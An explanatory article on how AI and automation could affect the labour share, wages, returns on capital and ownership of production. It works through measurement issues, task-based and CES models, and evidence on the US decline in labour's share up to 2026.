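# AI productivity gains, the labour share and who owns production

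## What is the labour share, and what does it mean to own production?

The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that people receive for working, as wages and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to profits, interest, rents and replacing worn-out equipment. Economists long thought the split was roughly constant. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*, in 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability one of the "best-established" facts in economic statistics, and others named it Bowley's law after an economist who had compiled the early figures. In the United States, the share stopped being stable around 2000. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to a record low of 52.8%, according to a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

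Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect how income is split between workers and owners because it can do work that people now earn wages for, and because somebody owns it. People often make four claims together in this debate: that AI raises output, lowers labour's share of income, lowers wages, and concentrates ownership of the means of production, meaning the machines, land, software and other things besides labour that production needs. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

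### One firm's income

A furniture maker with ten employees might sell $1.4 million of furniture in a year and pay other firms $400,000 for timber, electricity and supplies. The remaining $1 million is its value added, which is both the firm's contribution to the economy's output and the total income it has to divide. Ignoring taxes, the firm might divide that income as follows:

| Where the income goes | Amount | Part of value added |
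|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $600,000 | 60% |
| Replacing worn-out equipment (depreciation) | $150,000 | 15% |
| Normal return on capital | $100,000 | 10% |
| Economic rent | $150,000 | 15% |

The owners have $2 million invested in the workshop and its machines. If they could earn 5% elsewhere at similar risk, they need a normal return of $100,000 a year to keep their money in the workshop. The remaining $150,000 is more than they need, and economists call this extra income economic rent. It could come from a patent, a famous name or a lack of competitors.

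The firm's labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%. The return on capital is measured differently, as the $250,000 the owners earn after depreciation divided by their $2 million of capital, or 12.5%. If they doubled their capital to $4 million and this profit rose only to $400,000, the return would fall to 10%, but capital's share of the firm's income would rise if pay stayed the same.

Official statistics separate pay from other income fairly well, but they do not separate a normal return on capital from rent. For its productivity studies, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the yearly cost of using capital from the rate of return, depreciation, taxes and changes in asset prices. It calculates the corporate rate of return from the capital income corporations actually earned, so that rate includes any rent.

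In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a piece for the Tax Foundation think tank, DiSalvo and York divide up each dollar of US gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026. Employees received 50.4 cents. Depreciation accounted for nearly 17 cents, and interest, rents and after-tax profits for nearly 17 more, including 3.6 cents of rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Self-employed owners and partners earned 6.7 cents. Taxes on production and corporate profits took most of the rest. DiSalvo and York are right that capitalists don't receive all of the half that doesn't go to employees.

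### Pay, productivity and the share

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It ties pay to the labour share through an identity, a statement that holds by arithmetic whatever one believes about the economy. Write W for average hourly pay including benefits, H for hours worked, P for the price of output and Y for its quantity. Then:

labour share = (W × H) ÷ (P × Y) = (W ÷ P) ÷ (Y ÷ H)

The labour share is real hourly pay divided by output per hour. Suppose an hour of work produces $50 of goods and earns the worker $30, a share of 60%. If productivity grows 3%, to $51.50, and real pay grows 1%, to $30.30, the worker is better off but the labour share falls to 58.8%. Pay would have to rise to $30.90 to keep the share at 60%. After ten years at these rates, real pay would be about 10% higher and the labour share would be about 49%.

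*What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by the economist Jared Bernstein, gives the same identity in growth rates. The percentage change in the share equals pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. In the example, the share falls by roughly 2%, which is 1.2 percentage points when the share is 60%.

Both halves of the identity must use the same prices, but popular charts often break this rule. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly pay in US businesses rose 3.6% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the price of what businesses produced rose 4.7%, and productivity rose 2.1%. Together, these figures imply that labour's share shrank by about 3% of its level. Measured against consumer prices, though, real pay fell only 0.2%, because the prices of things workers buy rose less than the prices of things businesses produce.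 A chart that compares productivity with pay in consumer prices therefore combines the change in labour's share with the difference between price indexes. The Bureau found that this difference explained virtually all of the gap between productivity and pay from the early 1970s to about 2000. Over the next 15 years, productivity growth exceeded real pay growth by 1.1 percentage points, of which the falling labour share accounted for 0.6.

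Output per hour can rise because each worker has more machinery. Total factor productivity, which the bureau has also called multifactor productivity, is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is meant to measure the improvement that extra equipment does not explain. Statisticians combine the two inputs by weighting each by its share of costs. If output grows 3%, hours stay flat and capital grows 5%, labour productivity rises 3%. With a labour weight of 60%, capital contributes 40% of 5%, or 2 percentage points, of that growth, and total factor productivity rises 1%. With a labour weight of 50%, it would rise only 0.5%, so an error in the labour share leads to an error in estimates of technical progress.

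### What counts as labour income

Self-employment is the oldest difficulty in measuring the labour share. A plumber with her own van has one income, partly pay for her hours and partly a return on the van and tools, and no record separates the two. Counting none of that income as labour income lowers the share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead credits the self-employed with the average hourly pay of employees in their sector, which raises the share and sometimes gives absurd results. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, the pay it assigned to them exceeded their entire income, implying a negative return on their capital. An alternative is to assume that their capital earns what corporate capital earns and count the rest of their income as pay, but the data for that arrive too late for a quarterly series.

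The method affects the labour share's trend as well as its level. DiSalvo and York estimate that it now treats about half of self-employed income as capital income, compared with less than a fifth in 1990. In a review of research by the economist Roc Armenter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2016) attributed at least a third, and possibly half, of the fall in the headline share to its own method; the rest of the fall was real.

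US tax law also distorts the measured labour share, because people who run companies they own can often take their pay as profit. For high-income owners of one common type of company, this cut the total tax burden by 3.8 percentage points in 2017, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Rise of Pass-Throughs Understates Labor's Share of Income*. The underlying study, *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022), used 183,000 firms that had changed legal form to estimate how much "profit" was really pay. It attributes a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to the spread of firms whose owners can take pay as profit.

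Pay in company shares is also easy to miss, and counting it raises the labour share. *Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2021) calculates that it made up 36% of what highly skilled employees in US manufacturing earned in recent years, and that including it removes about a third of the fall in that sector's labour share. The paper's starting measure counts only cash wages. The official measure of pay is broader, though it does not record stock options when employees earn them, so the correction should remove less than a third of the fall in the headline series.

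The labour share also depends on whether depreciation is subtracted from income. The furniture maker's labour share is 60% of gross income but 71% of the $850,000 left after it replaces worn-out equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers the net figure better for measuring how workers share in what the economy can consume, and the gross figure better for judging whether pay keeps up with productivity. DiSalvo and York prefer net income with taxes also removed. On that basis, employees' pay went from about 69% in the late 1940s to 75% in the 1970s and back to 68.3% in 2026, which they call a round trip. But this figure covers only employees. The self-employed, many of them farmers, received another 18% of net income in the late 1940s and receive about 9% now, and DiSalvo and York think most of that income is pay for work. If all of it is, labour's share fell from about 87% to about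 77%.

A less familiar choice is how to count a firm's spending on software and research. US statisticians used to treat it as a running cost, like electricity. They have counted it as investment since 1999 for software and since 2013 for research and development. Suppose the furniture maker's staff spend $50,000 worth of time writing a design program. Under the newer rule the program is output, so value added rises to $1.05 million. Pay does not change, so the whole $50,000 counts as capital income and the labour share falls from 60% to 57%.

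Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2019), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, reversed this rule for the US accounts back to 1947 and found that the long decline vanished. Their 2020 version in *Econometrica* extends the result to 90 years. In their business-sector data for 2017, employees' pay is 52.3% of value added under the old treatment and 49.8% under the new one. This does not make the decline a mistake, because software does last for years and earn income for its owners. But one can dispute the statisticians' assumption that all of that income belongs to capital and none to the people who wrote the software. Such assets also lose value quickly. In the same data, businesses invested $829 billion in them in 2017, while $714 billion of the existing stock wore out or became obsolete. Net of depreciation, the change of rule lowers pay's share by only about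 half a percentage point, from 59.1% to 58.6%.

Measures of the labour share also differ in coverage. The headline US series covers businesses outside farming, which made up about 76% of the economy in 2025. It omits government and non-profit bodies because statisticians measure their output largely by what they pay their staff. That method pushes the labour share there towards 100%, so including them would raise the figure. Even so, the best-known ratio for the whole economy is lower than the business one, because it excludes self-employed people's earnings from labour income and divides by a total that includes taxes and homeowners' notional rent. By that measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

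### Labour's share and inequality between people

Suppose the furniture maker's manager gets a $45,000 raise and each of the other nine employees takes a $5,000 cut. The labour share is still 60%, because it combines everyone's pay, from a chief executive's salary to a cleaner's wages. As econjared points out, it could rise just because the best-paid earned more. To see how the worker in the middle is doing, one has to look at median pay, because a few very high salaries pull up the average.

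How a rise in capital's share affects inequality depends on who owns the capital. If the ten employees owned the workshop in equal parts, a shift from wages to profits would leave their total income unchanged. US ownership is far more concentrated. The wealthiest tenth of households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth in 2025 and the bottom half about 2%, according to the survey Barr cited in the speech that EconoTimes reported. He said wealthy households get much of their income from investments and business profits, while middle-class households depend mainly on paychecks. A falling labour share will therefore usually widen the gap between people, though the distinction between pay and profit blurs at the very top. Equitable Growth's *Preferential pass-through tax rates and the declining share of labor income* notes that the largest source of income for the top 0.1% is business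 income, which is a mixture of the two.

### Income rights and control rights

Owning a productive asset means having two rights. The first is the right to keep any income left after paying employees, suppliers, lenders and taxes, though the owner also bears any loss. The second is the right to decide whatever law and contracts leave open, such as who may use the asset, at what price, and whether to change it, sell it or shut it down.

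The people who receive a company's profit are not always the people who control it. Someone saving through a pension fund receives income from thousands of companies but controls none of them, because the fund's managers cast the votes. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each can control a company while receiving a small part of its profit. An AI company's shareholders may include founders, staff, investment funds and other technology companies, so knowing who receives the dividends may not reliably show who makes the decisions.

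Renting gives neither right in full. If the furniture maker subscribes to an AI model that designs chairs, it may use the model on the agreed terms until the subscription ends. After that, the supplier can raise the fee, alter the model, withdraw it or offer it to every rival. If the model becomes twice as useful, the furniture maker keeps the benefit only as long as other suppliers offer something nearly as good for less. The advantages of renting are that the firm needs little money at the start and the supplier bears the loss when the model goes out of date. Some developers let customers download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The supplier cannot take back a firm's own copy at will, but a licence may restrict how the firm uses it, and the firm still needs computers to run it.

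Renting also changes where income appears in the statistics. Suppose the furniture maker gives up equipment it owned and rents the equivalent for $100,000 a year. The rent counts as a purchased input, like timber, so the firm's value added falls to $900,000. Pay stays at $600,000, so the firm's labour share rises from 60% to 67% with no gain to its workers. The $100,000 becomes part of the supplier's value added, and most of it is capital income if the supplier employs few people.

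## How does automation change wages, labour's share and the return on capital?

In the standard models, giving workers more equipment raises their wages, whatever it does to labour's share. Automating their tasks can raise or lower their wages. Both appear in a firm's accounts as investment, so they are easy to confuse.

### More machines per worker

The effect of extra capital on labour's share depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using about 5% more capital per worker, σ is 0.5. Economists call capital and labour gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

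The usual way to build this into an equation is the constant-elasticity production function. Write Y for output, K for capital, L for labour, A for the general level of productivity and a for the weight on capital:

Y = A × [a × K^m + (1 − a) × L^m]^(1/m), where m = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes A × K^a × L^(1−a), known as the Cobb–Douglas function.) In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, which is the output that one more unit of it adds. Differentiating the function gives these earnings:

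- earnings per unit of capital: R = a × A^m × (Y ÷ K)^(1−m)
- wage: w = (1 − a) × A^m × (Y ÷ L)^(1−m)

Multiplying each by the quantity of its input and dividing one by the other leaves the ratio of capital income to labour income:

(R × K) ÷ (w × L) = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K ÷ L)^m

More capital per worker raises capital's share of income if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. It raises labour's share if σ is below 1 and leaves both shares unchanged if σ is exactly 1.

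Suppose each worker in an economy produces $100 and receives $60 of it, and capital per worker then doubles while technology stays the same. If the starting amount of capital per worker is set to 1, *a* equals capital's starting share, 0.4. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio of capital to labour income rises from 0.667 to 0.667 × √2, or 0.943, so labour's share falls to 1 ÷ 1.943, about 51%. The table shows results for three elasticities, with the return on capital measured before depreciation.

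| Elasticity | Output per worker | Pay per worker | Labour's share | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | $100 | $60 | 60% | – |
| 0.5 | $125 | $94 (up 56%) | 75% | down 61% |
| 1 | $132 | $79 (up 32%) | 60% | down 34% |
| 2 | $136 | $70 (up 17%) | about 51% | down 18% |

Wages rise in every row, including the one where labour's share drops by almost nine percentage points. *Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu, 2024) proves that more capital never lowers wages if technology is fixed, markets are competitive and returns to scale are constant, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Extra machines make workers more useful and other machines less useful, which is also why the return per unit of capital falls in every row. At an elasticity of 0.5, it falls so far that the owners earn less from twice as much capital ($31 per worker instead of $40).

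Most careful estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9, close enough to 1 to make a constant labour share look like a reasonable assumption. But the less precise estimates tended to be larger, a sign that researchers and journals had favoured big, statistically significant results. Correcting for that bias lowered the average to 0.5, and giving more weight to the methods they consider best lowered it to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the margin of error. At 0.3, doubling capital per worker would raise labour's share from 60% to 88%, so growth in ordinary capital alone would be a poor explanation for a falling share.

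It is doubtful how much of this applies to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, cautions that the existing estimates describe traditional capital. The research review *AI and jobs* (2025) adds that an economy-wide figure combines too many kinds of capital to reveal much about AI. The economist Joel Prakken argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations. If so, they raise the overall elasticity above 1 while their price is falling fast, which should increase capital's share. He had seen no sign of this in US data by early 2026.

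AI can lower labour's share of income while raising wages, even when it substitutes fairly easily for labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital. Firms combine it with labour, then combine that bundle with ordinary equipment. In this model, more AI lowers labour's share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but it lowers wages only if that elasticity exceeds about 3. At Yango's chosen value of 2, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.4% and wages by 0.35%, while labour's share falls by about 1% of its level.

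Acemoglu's proof covers only two inputs, so it does not rule out the wage loss at elasticities above 3 in Yango's model, which has three. At such elasticities, AI acts like additional workers who must share the existing equipment. If firms bought more equipment until its return was back to normal, wages in this model would not fall at any elasticity. Yango regards values above 3 as outside the range of existing estimates, but those estimates are for ordinary capital, so they are weaker evidence about AI.

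### Moving tasks to machines

So far this section has only considered an increase in the number of machines. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models what happens when machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before. In the model, production consists of many tasks, each done by either labour or capital, and automation shifts some of them from labour to capital.

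Suppose making furniture takes 100 tasks, from sawing to invoicing, and each task accounts for 1% of total costs, even if it becomes cheaper. People do 60 of the tasks and machines do 40, so labour's share is 60%. Machines then take over five of the tasks done by people.

The immediate effect is displacement, which cuts labour's share from 60% to 55%. Since the average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker, it would fall by 8.3% if output stayed the same. The average wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than 60 ÷ 55 − 1, or about 9.1%. Adding machines without moving tasks always raises output enough to offset a fall in labour's share. When capital per worker doubled at an elasticity of 2, output needed to rise 17% and rose 36%.

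The productivity effect works against displacement. Firms automate to save money, and lower costs let them produce more. Suppose a person had cost 30% more than a machine in the five newly automated tasks. At first, output rises by only 0.8%, because the existing machines now have to cover 45 tasks instead of 40. Wages fall by 7.6%, and the price of hiring a machine rises by 13%.

That higher price makes machines a better investment, so savers pay for more of them. If this continues until the hire price returns to its starting level, capital per worker will have grown by 26% and output per worker by almost 12%, more than the 9.1% needed to keep wages from falling. Wages end up 2.4% above their starting level, though labour's share is still 55%. Workers bear the loss early, and the recovery takes as long as the investment does.

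The last step is reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. If five of the machines' tasks are replaced by newer, more complicated versions that people do better, labour's share returns to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show that such tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Using industry data, they attribute the slow growth in demand for labour over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

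New tasks may not arrive as fast as old ones disappear. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, automation makes labour cheaper, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent work for people. But if capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, this stabilising effect fails and machines take over every task. In the simulations in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 40% with no reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for people) and about 60% when new tasks balance automation. The strength of reinstatement is an assumption in these simulations, and nobody has a good estimate of it for AI.

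Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but barely improves productivity. Supermarket self-checkout might be an example. In the furniture case, if a person had cost only 2% more than the machine in the five tasks, labour's share would still fall to 55%, but wages would eventually rise by only 0.2% instead of 2.4%. If the person had cost ten times as much as the machine, wages would eventually rise by 23%, with the same labour share. So one can infer very little about wages from a fall in labour's share without also knowing how much the technology saved. On this account, the AI systems to worry about are those that can replace workers but barely reduce costs.

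Adding machines and moving tasks from workers to machines are not always separate changes, because abundant capital may encourage firms to automate. In Acemoglu's 2024 paper, if more saving leads firms to choose more automated methods, the displacement of workers can outweigh the benefit of better equipment, and wages fall. In his growth model, wages still rise in the long run because of technologies that make labour more productive, but a higher saving rate cuts wages at first and can slow their growth afterwards.

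### Has a falling share raised wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that labour's share in rich countries is above the level that would maximise wages. The wage is labour's share, λ, times output per hour, and output per hour depends on λ because a production method that relies more on capital may be more productive. The wage is zero when λ is zero. It rises with λ at first, but falls once output per hour shrinks faster than λ grows. The wage peaks where a 1% rise in λ reduces output per hour by 1%. Autor and Kausik prove that, with competition and constant returns, this wage-maximising share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of labour.

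They then fitted a constant-elasticity function to US data for 1954 to 2019 and to data for ten European countries and Japan from 1995 onwards. The estimated elasticity was 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries together. They conclude that labour's share was above the wage-maximising level in all twelve countries. A 1% fall in the US share, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by 2.4%. Since the US share fell by about 0.1% a year, they attribute 16% of real wage growth over the period to that fall. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

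These figures imply that automation is very productive. If a 1% fall in labour's share raises wages by 2.4%, it must raise output per hour by about 3.4% with no additional capital. At that rate, a fall from 60% to 55% would raise output by roughly 30%. In the furniture example, the same fall raised output by only 0.8% with the stock of machines fixed.

The large effect comes from the unit in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. When the elasticity is close to 1, their formula for output per hour is roughly A × k^(1−λ), where λ is labour's share and k is capital per hour of labour in dollars or euros. Lowering λ while holding A fixed raises output if k is above 1 and reduces it if k is below 1, which depends on the unit. If capital is $200 per hour of work and labour's share is 60%, a 1% fall in the share raises wages by about 2.2% under the formula. If the same capital is measured in thousands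 of dollars, k is 0.2 and the same fall lowers wages by about 2%.

Economists can avoid this by normalising the function, which means measuring each input relative to a chosen starting point, as the doubling example did. Skipping this step also tends to inflate estimates of the elasticity, according to Gechert and colleagues. The objection does not undermine Autor and Kausik's theorem, but it does undermine their verdict on the twelve countries and the 16% figure, unless someone can reproduce them with a measure that does not depend on the currency unit.

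The theorem assumes constant returns and competition, which describe AI poorly. A developer spends heavily to train a model and comparatively little to serve each extra customer, so if it charged only the cost of serving one more customer, as in textbook competition, it would never recover the cost of training. The theorem also compares different labour shares at the same amount of capital per hour worked, whereas automation changes that amount. Automation attracts investment, and if it puts people out of work, it also raises capital per hour by reducing the hours worked. In that case, the average wage of those still employed leaves out the people who lost most.

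Autor and Kausik acknowledge that a rise in the average wage could hide losses in some sectors and an increase in inequality. They restrict their argument to falls in labour's share that come from technology or investment. They show that labour's share can fall while wages rise, which was already possible in the furniture example.

### How readily people supply capital

Wages in the furniture example recovered only because savers kept paying for machines until the hire price had returned to its old level. Economists have known for decades how much follows from that assumption. With competition and constant returns, any gain in total factor productivity has to go to somebody:

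productivity gain = labour's share × wage growth + capital's share × growth in the hire price of capital

If the hire price returns to its starting level, the last term is zero and workers get the whole gain, a result the economist Herbert Simon reached in 1965. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) derives a modern version, in which new technology raises the average wage if investment goods such as machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have. It also finds that new technology is unlikely to lower all workers' wages at once.

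But savers may require a permanently higher return to own more capital. In the furniture example, wages end up lower than they started if the hire price settles more than about 3% above its original level.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, explain why the return might stay high. The textbook model in effect has a single family that lives for ever. Whenever the return on wealth exceeds the rate at which this family discounts the future, it goes on saving until the return falls back. Real fortunes do not last like that, because businesses fail and heirs spend what they inherit. Moll and colleagues assume that in any year each household has a fixed chance of losing all its wealth and having to start again from its wages. Someone must always be rebuilding the capital that others have run down, and people do this only if the return is attractive. In their simplest model the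 long-run return is

r = d + p × θ × n

where d is the rate at which households discount the future, p is the yearly chance of losing one's wealth, θ measures how reluctant people are to postpone spending, and n is capital's share of income after depreciation. With their values of 4.5% for p and 2 for θ, a rise of ten percentage points in capital's net share adds 0.9 points to the return. Automation raises n, so it raises r for good. This is the opposite of what happened when capital per worker doubled, because there the supply of machines had grown and here the demand for them has.

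Their numerical example assumes that automation caused all of the increase in capital's gross share in the United States between 1980 and 2014, from 34.5% to 43%. If automating a task cuts its cost by 30%, total factor productivity rises by only 2.5%. Output rises by 11% and the return on wealth goes from 6.5% to 7.2%. Average wages are 3% lower in 2020 and still 1% lower in the long run. In the version with the immortal family, the same automation sets off a larger investment boom and wages rise. The two versions differ only in how much more capital people supply when the return rises. In the first version, a rise of one percentage point already increases the supply by roughly 50%. Moll and colleagues think the evidence points to a smaller response, which would be worse for wages.

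The supply of capital may be more elastic in a country that can borrow freely abroad, because foreign savers can fund its machines without a large rise in the return. Workers there would keep more of the gain, though some of the capital income would leave the country.

The higher return on capital also changes who owns it. A larger capital share favours the rich even if ownership stays the same, but Moll and colleagues calculate that this effect is small. In 1980 the top 1% of Americans by income received about 15% of capital income and 8% of labour income, so moving one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would have raised their share of national income by only 0.07 points. Their actual share rose from 10% to 20% between 1980 and 2012.

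A persistently higher return increases inequality more, because a family that avoids losing its fortune can reinvest at the higher rate year after year and pull away from everyone else. In a fuller version of the model, which includes risky investments, automation on the same scale cuts the total income of households in the bottom half by 5% to 10% and raises that of the top 0.1% by 55%. The model reproduces roughly 70% of the increase in inequality among the highest incomes. These estimates assume that automation alone caused the decline in labour's share, though Moll and colleagues are clear that it did not.

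Moll and colleagues find that the return on US business capital rose by one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020, and that the return on the wealth of the top 1% has risen by between half a point and two points since the 1980s. The return on safe assets such as government bonds fell by about three points between 1960 and 2020, which seems to contradict the theory that automation raises returns, but they reply that the rich mostly own businesses, and often borrow to do so. The higher returns on business capital and top wealth fit the theory, but they include any profit from market power, so automation need not be the cause.

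### What market power changes

The results above largely hold when market power is constant, but growing market power can undermine them. In Acemoglu's 2024 model, a monopolist sells the technology, but wages remain a fixed multiple of the worker's marginal product, so they move in the same direction as they would under competition.

In the furniture trade before the automation, people did 60 of the 100 tasks. If that division of tasks stays the same but the firms stop competing and raise their prices to 9.1% above cost, labour's share falls from 60% to 55%, the share of income that pays for machines falls from 40% to about 37%, and economic rent takes the remaining 8%. Labour's share falls by as much as it did when machines took over five tasks, but output per worker does not rise, so real wages are 8.3% lower. New investment will not reverse that loss. If anything, firms would install fewer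 machines, because each one now earns less than it adds to output.

The working-paper version of *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) made its result conditional on new technology not reducing competition. Autor and Kausik likewise expect wages to fall with labour's share where the decline reflects market power. Moll and colleagues add markups to their model and find that they have the same effect on the top of the wealth distribution as automation that lowers labour's share by the same amount. Either automation or weaker competition could therefore explain a falling labour share and growing fortunes. Investment and output per worker are better clues, since automation should raise both.

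Employers can have power over wages as well as prices. Where few firms compete for staff, employers can pay workers less than their marginal product, and automation that removes alternative jobs lets them pay even less.

The seller of the machine may be the one with market power. In the furniture example, a person cost 30% more than a machine in the five automated tasks, and that saving eventually raised wages. A sole supplier of an AI system that did those tasks could set its price just below the cost of the person. Firms would still buy it and people would still lose the work, but the supplier would keep nearly all of the saving, so everyone else would gain about as little from a highly productive technology as from a so-so one.

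## Why has labour's share fallen, and is AI the cause?

Labour's share of US business income fell by about a sixth between early 2000 and the third quarter of 2026. Most of that fall came before firms had generative AI, so AI cannot have caused that part. But the share has dropped quickly again since 2025, during an AI investment boom, and economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent drop.

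### The US record

The best-known series on labour's share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, starts in 1947 and covers businesses outside farming. The share peaked at 66.2% in 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s and 61.7% for the 1990s, and the newsletter Popular Information gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000. Since 2010 the share has mostly been between 54% and 57%. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, which the Bureau calls the lowest in the series.

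That seems to contradict the widely quoted 52.8% published for the second quarter, but that figure is now out of date. In November the Bureau revised its figures back to 2021, after an update to the national accounts. The revised data on labour costs and prices imply about 53.4% for the second quarter of 2026 and about 53.9% for the third quarter of 2025, so labour's share fell by roughly 0.9 percentage points in a year.

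The 53.0% figure may also be revised. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). A higher estimate of output lowers labour's share unless the estimate of pay rises too. The next update is due on December 8.

The other common measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total earned in the economy. The yearly figures below come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, except the last, which comes from International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

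| Period | Employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2010 | 53.0% |
| 2019 | 53.3% |
| 2020 | 54.6% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2024 | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

This measure is lower than the business measure mainly because it counts no self-employment income as pay and divides by a broader total.

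Employees' share is on course to fall below half in 2026, for the first time since 1929, though this isn't certain. The first-quarter figure was 51.0% before the autumn revision, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind*. The average for the year will be below half only if the revision lowered the early quarters or the share fell further in the fourth quarter. Both are plausible, since the same revision helped bring the 2024 figure down from 51.9% to 51.4%. The comparison with 1929 is less meaningful than it sounds, because far more Americans then worked for themselves, many of them on farms, and this measure ignores their earnings.

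Most of what employees lost went to corporate profits. Corporate earnings reached $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, or 13.37% of gross domestic product, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). They grew 23% in a year while the economy grew 6% in current dollars, which implies their share rose by almost two percentage points. Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, thinks profits this high leave little room for the further growth Wall Street expects.

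The economist Dean Baker, in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026), puts after-tax profits at 12.2% of gross domestic product, up from 5.8% in 2000. This 6.4-point rise nearly matches the 7-point fall in employees' share over the same period, although corporate tax cuts account for part of the rise. Baker values the shift at $15,400 a year per household. His estimate assumes that output would have been just as high had profits stayed low, which may be wrong if productive automation caused some of the fall in labour's share.

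The think tank ITIF correctly objects that income besides profits has also outgrown wages, but this makes little difference. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose 68%, while the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves rose 92%. That rent is only about 3.6% of gross domestic income, and it would be about 3.2% if it had grown at the same rate as wages.

### Explanations older than generative AI

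Some of the fall in labour's share since 2000 comes from accounting. When Koh and colleagues went back to treating software and research as running costs, the long decline disappeared. Barr, the Federal Reserve official whose speech EconoTimes reported, agrees that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the fall, but said a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Even if software and research accounted for the whole fall, that would not explain why so much income now goes to the owners of such assets.

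Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, attribute the fall to cheaper capital goods, especially computers. They found that labour's share of corporate income fell by about five percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012, and that it fell more in countries where equipment prices dropped faster. From this pattern they estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 1.25 and concluded that cheaper equipment explained roughly half of the fall. But the direction of the effect depends on that elasticity. At the values of 0.3 to 0.5 that Gechert and colleagues arrived at, firms spend a smaller share of their income on machines as machines get cheaper, so labour's share rises.

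In the task model, moving work to machines lowers labour's share even when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) provides direct evidence from France. Manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 paid a smaller share of their income to workers, even though they hired more people, while their competitors cut jobs. The evidence for the whole US economy is weaker, because Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement largely from falling labour shares within industries, after allowing for changes in the prices of labour and capital. Anything else that lowers an industry's labour share, such as weaker competition, can therefore be mistaken for automation.

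Trade could have had a similar effect if American firms moved the most labour-intensive stages of production abroad and kept the rest. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, found that labour's share fell most in the industries where competition from imports grew most. If that relationship is causal, it accounts for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points that the payroll share lost over 25 years. But labour's share also fell in China and Mexico, which received much of the work. Trade is also a poor explanation for recent years, because labour's share now seems to be falling across all industries, as Richard Audoly of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told Scheid.

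Labour's share can also fall without any firm changing how it divides its income. Suppose one firm pays workers 70% of its value added, its rival pays 40%, and each produces half of the industry's value added. Labour's share across the industry is 55%. If the rival grows to three-quarters of the industry, labour's share drops to 47.5%. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in US census data for 1982 to 2012. The labour share of the average firm hardly changed, but sales moved to large, productive firms that spend relatively little on labour, and the fall was greatest in industries where sales became most concentrated. The census data can't establish why those firms grew. The firms may have had better technology, or found ways to keep competitors out.

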